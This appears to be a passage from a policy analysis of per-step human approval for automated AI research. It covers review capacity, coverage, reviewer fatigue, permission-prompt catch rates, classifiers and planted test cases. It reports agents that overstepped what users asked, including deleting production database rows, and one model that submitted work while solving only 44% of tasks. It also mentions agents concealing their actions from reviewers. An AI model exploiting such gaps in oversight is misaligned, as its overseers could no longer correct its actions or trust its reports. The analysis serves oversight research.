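Making the machines faster doesn't help much if people take most of the time. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, expresses this limit. If a share p of a process becomes N times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

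S(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. However large N is, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

With five minutes of training and ten of approval, training is a third of the cycle, so p is 1/3. Machines ten times as fast would speed up the loop by a factor of only 1.43, and infinitely fast ones by 1.5. Cutting the review from ten minutes to five would help as much as infinitely fast machines. With a 30-day training run and a one-day approval, faster machines could speed up the loop by a factor of up to 31. But if better hardware and methods shortened the run to three days, the same one-day approval would take up a quarter of the total time. A rule that slows research only slightly today may therefore slow it a lot after a few years of progress, which supporters of a slower pace may well welcome.

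Anthropic regards its code-review bottleneck as an example of this law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it more generally to human work with AI agents. In Liang's model, the human effort of checking grows in proportion to output. Better agents reduce the effort per unit, but doubling the output still doubles the effort. Liang concedes that automatic tests or formal proofs could break this link, since a person would no longer have to inspect everything. A legal requirement for per-step approval would preserve it, because twice as many experiments would need twice as many decisions, however reliable the agents were.

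Economic models of research usually allow for more flexibility than Amdahl's law does. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), machines can do a share α of research tasks, people supply an amount of labour L, and σ measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others. If tasks are poor substitutes, so that σ is between 0 and 1, then even with unlimited computing power research capacity cannot exceed

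L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With 90% of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. As σ approaches 0, the ceiling falls to 10 times, which is Amdahl's limit. Nothing can substitute for a required approval, so the lower ceiling is the better guide for this rule. It is unclear how close real AI research is to either ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could hold back progress.

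### Parallel branches and batches

While a request waits for approval, a laboratory can keep its machines in use by running other experiments. The swarms of agents that Karpathy envisages would do this anyway.

In the example laboratory, idle machines would cost much less than the reviewers' salaries. With ten-minute approvals, each of the ten machines would be idle for 16 hours a day, which comes to $320 a day in total at about $2 an hour per processor. But for a training run on 10,000 processors, a day of waiting would waste $480,000 if the company had nothing else to run on them.

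To keep a machine busy, the laboratory needs 1 + D/E branches (separate chains of experiments) per machine, where D is the approval time and E is the length of an experiment. If experiments take five minutes, a ten-minute approval requires three branches, one running while the other two wait, and a 200-minute approval requires 41. Total throughput then returns to 2,880 experiments a day, but review work also returns to 480 hours a day. Extra branches can therefore make up for slow decisions only if reviewers have time to spare.

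Each of the three branches still completes 96 experiments a day, and none can build on another branch's result until someone has approved it.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such sharing matters. Their agents competed in 30 past machine-learning contests and were scored by where they would have placed among the human entrants, with 100 as the best possible score. Agents on eight processors built on each other's solutions in one version, while in another they worked separately and began each attempt from scratch.

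| Time | Eight processors, shared results | Eight processors, no sharing | One processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 54.7 | 41.3 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 64.0 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 65.2 | 63.5 |

Early on, eight separate agents did almost as well as eight cooperating ones. After three days, their lead over a single processor was very small and well within the margin of error. This is strong evidence against the idea that parallel work fully hides the delay. However, the comparison overstates the damage from approval, because the separate agents could not build even on their own earlier attempts, while branches in a laboratory could use every approved result.

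Agents must also be able to manage parallel work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test with earlier models, agents that could run several jobs at once spent their time fixing coordination failures and did worse than agents that ran one job at a time. Newer agents seem to have largely overcome this problem.

The best theoretical case for batching, in which a person decides on many experiments at once, comes from bandit problems. In these, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and its "regret" is what it loses by not always choosing the best one. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) studies a learner that makes T choices but sees results only at the end of each of B batches. The upper bound on its regret is roughly T^(1/B) times the bound for a learner with immediate feedback. For 3,000 trials, this factor is about 55 with two batches, 7 with four and less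 than 3 with eight. Eight rounds of feedback could therefore provide much of the benefit of 3,000. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that two batches are too few to achieve the best possible regret in the long run.

Delay itself can do fairly little harm in such problems. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay only adds to the regret when payoffs follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it when an adversary chooses them. A research loop with a fixed score and fixed data seems closer to the first case. But the results on batches assume that the learner knows its options from the start, whereas an agent often gets its next idea from the last result.

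SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs across many machines, gave one agent 16 processors for Karpathy's program. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, mostly in batches of 10 to 13, and it reached the same best score nine times as fast as a simulated run on a single processor. At 12 experiments per batch, that is about 76 batches. If a person had taken ten minutes to approve each batch, the run would have taken about 21 hours instead of eight. If one reviewer had spent ten minutes on each experiment, the review alone would have taken more than 150 hours.

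But each wave depended on the one before. The agent tested six model widths at once and found that making the model much wider helped more than all its earlier adjustments. It then ran about 140 experiments to tune the wider model. If that result had still been waiting for approval, the agent would have had to tune the old model or do something unrelated, and much of that work would have been useless once approval came.

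Running fewer experiments reduces progress by a smaller proportion, because the early experiments contribute the most. SkyPilot's first 200 experiments produced about three quarters of the total improvement, and the last 200 or so produced almost none. If approval had limited the agent to 200 well-chosen experiments, it would still have achieved most of the improvement but missed the wider model.

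## How many changes people can review with care

The example laboratory's review time of ten minutes per experiment is an assumption, and the number of experiments people can approve depends heavily on it. Software companies have measured the speed of code review for about twenty years. Their records are the closest available evidence, because an experiment in a loop like Karpathy's is an edit to a program.

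### What a careful review has to establish

A reviewer who approves an experiment, or a change that comes out of one, needs to answer four questions:

- What does the change do? If it doubles a number, the reviewer must know what that number controls.
- Does it stay within its purpose? An agent whose task is to speed up training has no obvious reason to open a network connection.
- What could it affect outside the experiment? The code may reach other files or machines, and later experiments build on every kept change.
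- Does the score mean what it seems to mean? A loop that makes thousands of attempts at the same test will sometimes get a better result by luck, or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Only a reviewer who decides after the experiment can fully answer the question about the score. Even then it is hard, as Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, because the record of a short change that passed its tests may not show whether a second run would give the same result or whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. In one set of 1,750 agent runs that Jarmak discusses, one model submitted work in all its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

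A reviewer who enforces a red line doesn't need to judge whether an experiment is worth running, because how promising an experiment is doesn't determine whether it is safe. Anthropic regards judging which experiments are worth running as one of the areas where people still have an advantage, though a shrinking one. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone on a detour and asked its models to suggest a better next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's step in 64% of cases. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that let agents choose the experiments would waste some computing power, but its reviewers could spend all their time on the four questions above.

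### Review speed before AI wrote the code

In 2006 Smart Bear Software, which sold a code review tool, published a study of the tool's use at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the codebase. Smart Bear reported in CM Crossroads that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change exceeded 200 lines or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

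Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* estimates that a careful review finds 70 to 90% of the defects. It recommends spending at least five minutes even on a one-line change, because a single line can affect the whole system. The evidence for the speed limits is weaker than it looks, since the study counted only the defects that reviewers found. Large changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with.

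*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) covers nine million changes that Google's developers reviewed between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews, which suggests very roughly 40 minutes per change. The median time for the whole review process was under four hours, compared with about 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of Chrome OS and of projects at AMD and Microsoft.

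Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, almost seven times the example laboratory's 3,000 experiments, and they reviewed them all. They could do this because there were more than 25,000 developers and they reviewed each other's changes. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, so each new hire added roughly as much review capacity as review work, whereas each new agent adds only review work.

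Compared with these records, ten minutes looks optimistic for a change that a reviewer has to fully understand. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could cover about 67 lines in that time, but Google's developers seem to have spent about four times as long on much smaller changes. Experiments may need less time, since most are discarded and a reviewer can ignore style, but two minutes is below Smart Bear's minimum for a single line.

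### Review after AI began writing the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and its engineers submitted 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

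| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Commented reviews fell from 39% to 21% of the total, but the total tripled, so their number still rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The extra reviewing was either done by machines or consisted of approvals without comment. Such an approval can follow a careful reading, but pull requests were getting larger, so it seems unlikely that they needed so much less comment.

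The company had no obvious quality problem as a result. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and his colleagues caution that such measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They would also miss most of the harms a red line is meant to prevent, since a change that makes a model more dangerous may work as intended and never need reversing.

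For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. On thoroughness, 47% said they now fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19% said less often. One developer said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Many developers also encountered more authors who could not explain their own changes, which leaves the reviewer to work out what the change is for.

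The median developer in that survey spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. The example laboratory's 20 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week, so together they have three to five times the review capacity of 20 ordinary developers.

Estimates of how much AI has lengthened reviews vary widely. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), based on records from 22,000 developers, reports a fivefold increase in median review time. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that the average in the same data only about doubled. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for tracking engineering teams. Its report also compares each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other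 changes between those periods. Elapsed time includes waiting, so neither source measures how many minutes of attention a change now takes.

Research on the content of reviews is also unsettled. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase in review rounds. Studies cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human-written ones.

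There is stronger evidence that people leave much of this code unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found recorded human participation in about 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a record. But when people do take part, they often steer the agent rather than check its code independently, according to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

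Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, has the same problem. It reports a bottleneck in code review but gives no figures for the backlog. It expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and only review it.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of steps that a person examines:

coverage = reviewers × hours per day × reviews per hour ÷ steps per day,

up to a maximum of 100%. The example laboratory's reviewers can examine 20 × 6 × 6 = 720 of 3,000 experiments, or 24%. If they take weekends off while the agents keep working, coverage over the week is 17%.

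The table shows the coverage these 20 reviewers could achieve with other numbers of steps and review times. The figure in brackets is the approximate number of reviewers needed for full coverage if they were always busy.

| Steps per day | 2-minute reviews | 10-minute reviews | 30-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% (6) | 72% (28) | 24% (83) |
| 3,000 | 100% (17) | 24% (83) | 8% (250) |
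| 10,000 | 36% (56) | 7% (278) | 2% (833) |

To review 3,000 experiments at ten minutes each, the laboratory would need about 83 reviewers if they were always busy. Queues become very long then, so it would do better to plan for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time, which takes about 104.

The column for two-minute reviews is the most favorable to per-step approval. If two minutes were enough, the existing 20 reviewers could examine all 3,000 experiments with time to spare. Two minutes may well be enough for an experiment that only changes a number, but a few difficult experiments can take up most of the reviewers' time. If four experiments in five need two minutes and the fifth needs half an hour, the average is 7.6 minutes and the reviewers can cover only 32% of the experiments.

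A laboratory can have reviewers check a larger share of its changes by giving them less time for each one. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent examination that this tends to make reviews less careful. After promotions reduced the hours they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

If the rule covered only the changes that are kept, about 85 a day, the same 20 people could spend almost an hour and a half on each.

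### Hiring more reviewers

Reviewing one machine's daily experiments at ten minutes each takes 48 hours, or the full working day of eight people. The machine costs about $48 a day.

Hiring looks even less promising if the agents' output compounds. *Flow-by-Flow* models review work that grows by a fixed percentage each year. If the number of reviewers would otherwise stay the same, doubling it once postpones the overload by

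ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

years, where g is the annual growth rate of the work. At 30% growth, that is 2.6 years. If the work tripled every year, which is roughly how fast pull requests grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, doubling the staff would buy less than eight months. Adding the same number of reviewers every year doesn't solve the problem either, because compound growth eventually overtakes any steady addition. The staff would have to grow by at least the same percentage as the work.

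The model is theoretical and concerns fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work and the institution cannot control how much arrives. A laboratory, by contrast, can switch its agents off, and its computing power limits how many experiments they can run. It could keep full coverage indefinitely by adding machines only as fast as it hires reviewers. But each machine would need eight reviewers, so few laboratories would do this unless a rule also bound their competitors.

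Developers seem to prefer having authors check their own work over adding review staff. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% put a requirement that authors do so before asking for a review among the two most helpful measures, while 11% chose more reviewers or more review hours. Part of the gap may arise because fewer developers had seen extra staff or hours tried.

### Summaries written by AI

Summaries can shorten each review, and many developers already use AI this way. Among those Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand a change, and 68% thought it made their reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for reviews had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

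When a person reads only a summary of a change, whether they have meaningfully approved the change depends on what the summary leaves out. In an example from Jarmak, an agent learns that developers have renamed an interface, that a temporary wrapper keeps the old name working, and that one service still needs the wrapper if someone has to undo the release. A short summary keeps the first two facts and drops the third as a minor detail. Weeks later, someone asks whether it is safe to remove the wrapper and gets a confident but incomplete answer. Jarmak recommends keeping the raw record unaltered so that people can trace a statement back to its source, but doing so takes up some of the time the summary saved.

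The Cisco study offers some support for summaries. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers complacent. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

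This probably doesn't carry over to agents. The Cisco authors had to think through their work again to explain it, whereas an agent can produce a fluent explanation without checking anything. The Cisco authors also had little reason to mislead a colleague. If an agent were concealing what it was doing, a reviewer should not rely on its own summary. A summary from a separate AI system would be safer, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that people who base their approval on an unverified AI checker are certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

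### Tools that make claims cheap to check

A computer can check some claims, so the reviewer needs no summary of them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts mathematics and computer science with most other sciences on this point. A program such as Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof, however long, but testing a new idea in biology means waiting for cells to grow.

Machine-learning experiments fall in between. A tool can confirm that the agent edited only `train.py`, that `prepare.py` is unchanged, that the program made no network connections, and that a second run gives a similar score. Rerunning each of the day's 85 kept changes three times would take about 21 hours of machine time, or 9% of what ten machines provide in a day, and almost none of the reviewers' time. These checks cover much of what a reviewer needs to know about whether a change stayed within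 its limits, and some of what they need to know about its score.

Jarmak distinguishes between a check that ran properly on the right version of the code and a check that can tell good work from bad. The first doesn't show that the score measures the right thing, and repeating a flawed test gives the same misleading answer. There is also no standard test for whether a change that makes a small model train faster would make a later, larger model harder to control.

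AI reviewers can look for problems that no fixed test covers. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase. Anthropic tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool adds to human review, but it is a poor substitute for it because about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

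Even if software checked every result perfectly, reviewers would still need to understand the results. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects mathematicians to suffer from "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A proof confirmed by Lean is correct whether or not anyone understands it, but Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless. If tools cut the average review from ten minutes to five, the example laboratory could review 48% of its experiments instead of 24%, but more than 1,500 a day would still run without review.

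## How attention holds up over many approval requests

Coverage treats a change as examined once a reviewer has looked at it, whether or not the reviewer would have noticed anything wrong. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a harmful step refuses it, and both quantities matter:

chance of stopping a harmful step = coverage × catch rate.

In the example laboratory, ten-minute reviews cover 24% of experiments. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful experiments that they review, which is in the middle of Smart Bear's range for ordinary software defects, they stop about 19% of all harmful experiments. The laboratory could instead review every experiment for two minutes, but it would be worse off if these quick reviews caught less than 19% of the harmful ones.

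Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automated systems wears down the skills and attention an overseer needs. As a system does more by itself, its operator becomes less prepared to step in, which Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983.

### One dangerous command per session

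The most direct evidence on how often people catch dangerous actions by AI agents comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a purpose-built test environment and approved or refused the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

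They refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind "auto mode", which can replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
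| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the tester would have raised the classifier's catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized where in the session the dangerous command appeared. Breaks and shorter shifts might prevent the decline, but they wouldn't help with the roughly 83% of dangerous commands that testers missed even early in a session.

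A reviewer in the example laboratory who spent two minutes on each experiment would reach fifty requests in under two hours. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would review only 36 a day. If every command needed approval, each of the 20 reviewers would face 750 requests a day, or one every 29 seconds.

### How far the result applies to research

Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had no stake in the code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a destructive command could do no real damage in a test environment. People guarding their own company's models would presumably take more care. But some features of the study made the task easier than real oversight. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful change to a training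 program might look ordinary.

The classifier also misses dangerous actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands would still have let 11% through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which introduced the feature in March, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

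Approving a shell command also differs from approving an experiment, because a reviewer of commands may not have enough information, however attentive they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a person who approves it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In Karpathy's loop, the command that starts training can be the same every time, so a reviewer of commands could see an identical line 288 times a day while the important changes were all in the edited file, which a reviewer of experiments would at least see.

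Experiments also require research judgment, and people may defer to an agent's judgment even when they aren't tired. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis and again at the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

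On the four analytical decisions, the practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and these figures don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. Still, the participants had only five such decisions, and on most of them they followed a recommendation chosen by coin flip. An approval from a well-rested expert may therefore add less independent judgment than the expert believes.

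### When more review lets more danger through

If attention declines with the number of requests, a harmless request has a cost, because it uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to decline. Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at the 65th request and stays there.

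Turan applies this to 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labels 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run immediately. A dangerous action gets through if the guard scores it too low or if the tired reviewer approves it.

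| Reviewer capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real reviewers, and says the result follows directly from it. The curve is also generous to reviewers, since even the most exhausted one catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were freshest. Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives some support to the general idea that review weakens as requests accumulate, because its reviewers check less as the queue grows even though they never tire.

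Sending the reviewer only some requests helps only if the guard is better than chance at picking out dangerous actions. In Turan's formula, an extra review never makes earlier ones worse, and it still has at least a 20% chance of catching something. If the guard chose at random, the safest policy would be to send everything. A good guard improves on this by removing harmless requests, so the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner.

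In the example laboratory, each reviewer would have to handle 150 experiments a day to cover all 3,000. With a capacity of 25 and a fresh start every morning, reviewers would catch about 44% of the harmful experiments on average, according to Turan's formula. If a filter instead passed each reviewer only 25 experiments a day, the reviewer would catch every harmful one among them. The filter would work better overall if it passed on more than 44% of the harmful experiments. A random filter would pass on 17% of them. Software could probably do much better than a random filter at flagging edits that open a network connection, but perhaps not at flagging changes that would make a later model harder to control.

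### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It thinks that many users approve the prompts reflexively.

But perhaps users approve nearly everything because nearly everything is harmless. If a share h of requests is harmful, reviewers catch a share c of those, and they refuse a share f of the harmless ones, then

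approval rate = 1 − h × c − (1 − h) × f.

When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how many they catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers refuse 3% of the harmless ones, for example because they would rather do something another way. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests approves 96.9% of all requests, and one who catches 5% approves 97.0%. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked only about one action in 47,000 in August, so a fully attentive reviewer of its agents might well approve more than 99.99% of requests.

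The rejected plans are weak evidence too. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans. The contrast may therefore arise partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. It still suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them.

Anthropic's data on actual harm avoids this problem because it measures what happened after the approvals. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database,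 compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These sessions were not a random sample. The pipeline may flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes, in which case the percentages are not comparable. Users could also choose their mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Some harmful actions under "manual approval" may never have been shown to a person, because many users have set rules that let common commands run without a prompt.

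The same difficulty arises in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public repositories, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

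Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents may have improved. They take the fall in comments as a sign of less careful reading, though better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But experienced users may have learned to give agents clearer instructions and received better code as a result.

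### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. Prescribing software alerts doctors when a drug may interact badly with another, and doctors can override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Clinicians are treating real patients, so a lack of any stake in the outcome can't explain the overrides.

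Many of the overrides were correct, because the alert was irrelevant or the doctor was already managing the risk. The share of overrides that evaluators judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. An 80% override rate could therefore come from doctors sensibly dismissing bad alerts or from doctors no longer reading them. According to Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of medicines information, clinicians have overridden even well-founded warnings of serious reactions up to 74% of the time, and they override repeated alerts more often than new ones.

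*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would be expected to override all kinds of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had more inappropriate overrides than any other kind but not the highest override rate, which suggests that clinicians underestimated these warnings. If so, clearer warnings might help more than fewer warnings. Ray and colleagues propose detecting fatigue by looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline.

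Hospital software warns about only some prescriptions. Requiring approval of every experiment would be more like issuing an alert for every prescription. An even larger share of the requests would be harmless, so reviewers would have even more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Planted test cases

A laboratory can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Suppose two laboratories each approve 99.9% of their experiments. If reviewers at the first catch 80 of 100 planted requests, its high approval rate mostly reflects harmless work. If reviewers at the second catch only five, most of its approvals are probably nominal, meaning that someone recorded them without considering the step. The catch rate doesn't depend on how common real harm is, which the laboratory usually doesn't know.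 Anthropic's study used this method, with one planted command per tester.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing reviewers with invented failures, outputs known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The right answer may be unclear in cases from the laboratory's own history, so assessors should first judge those cases with plenty of time and resources. The laboratory can then compare their verdicts with reviewers' decisions under a normal workload.

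Deciding whether an action is safe can be difficult. Turan had a language model play three types of reviewer and classify the 125 actions. The "cautious" reviewer classified 45 as safe, and the "pragmatic" reviewer 87. A laboratory could use only cases on which all experts agree, but these are probably also the easiest to catch.

The test also needs harmless requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every unsafe one but stop the research. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment testing how different displays of the same agent's actions affect decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. In it, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions.

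In the example laboratory, one planted harmful case per reviewer per day would take up 20 of the 720 daily reviews, or about 3%. A five-day week would give 100 cases. If the reviewers caught half of them, the team's true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Measuring a single reviewer as precisely would take 20 weeks, and finding out whether that person does worse in the afternoon would take longer.

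Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work towards the measure instead of its purpose. For instance, reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases. A reviewer who expects to find one harmful request a day also probably looks harder than one who has found none in a year. The measured rate may therefore hold only while the planting continues, which would be a good reason to continue it indefinitely.

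Software can catch the easiest test cases to plant, such as an edit that opens a network connection, on its own. A laboratory would struggle to produce realistic examples of subtler changes that make a later model harder to control, so reviewers who caught every planted network connection might still miss most of what the red line is meant to prevent.

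## Reviewing only a sample of the changes

At ten minutes each, the example laboratory's reviewers can examine 720 of its 3,000 daily experiments. If the laboratory doesn't want its loops to wait for the rest, it has to choose which experiments people examine and when. It has three main options:

- **Random sampling** gives every step the same chance of selection, whatever the step looks like.
- **Risk-based selection** uses a rule or a score to pick out the steps most likely to do harm.
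- **Review after the fact** lets steps run first. People then examine some of them, chosen at random or by risk.

If the laboratory selects steps before they run, either at random or by risk, it can hold each selected step until a person approves or rejects it. The other steps run without waiting. If review happens only after a step has run, the reviewer can remove a bad change from the code but cannot recall data that an agent has already sent to an outside server. By the next morning, each of the ten loops has also built eight or nine more kept changes on top of the one under review.

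None of these options satisfies a rule that requires approval of each step, since most steps run without anyone approving them. Supporters have to argue that the options catch enough of the harm anyway.

### What a random sample can find

Let f be the coverage, s the catch rate and n the number of harmful steps. Reviewers stop each harmful step with probability f × s, so it escapes with probability 1 − fs. If the steps escape independently of each other, all n escape with probability (1 − fs)^n, so

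chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − fs)^n.

The table applies this to the example laboratory, where f is 0.24.

| Harmful steps | Perfect reviewer | Catch rate 67% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 83% | 28% |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 81% |

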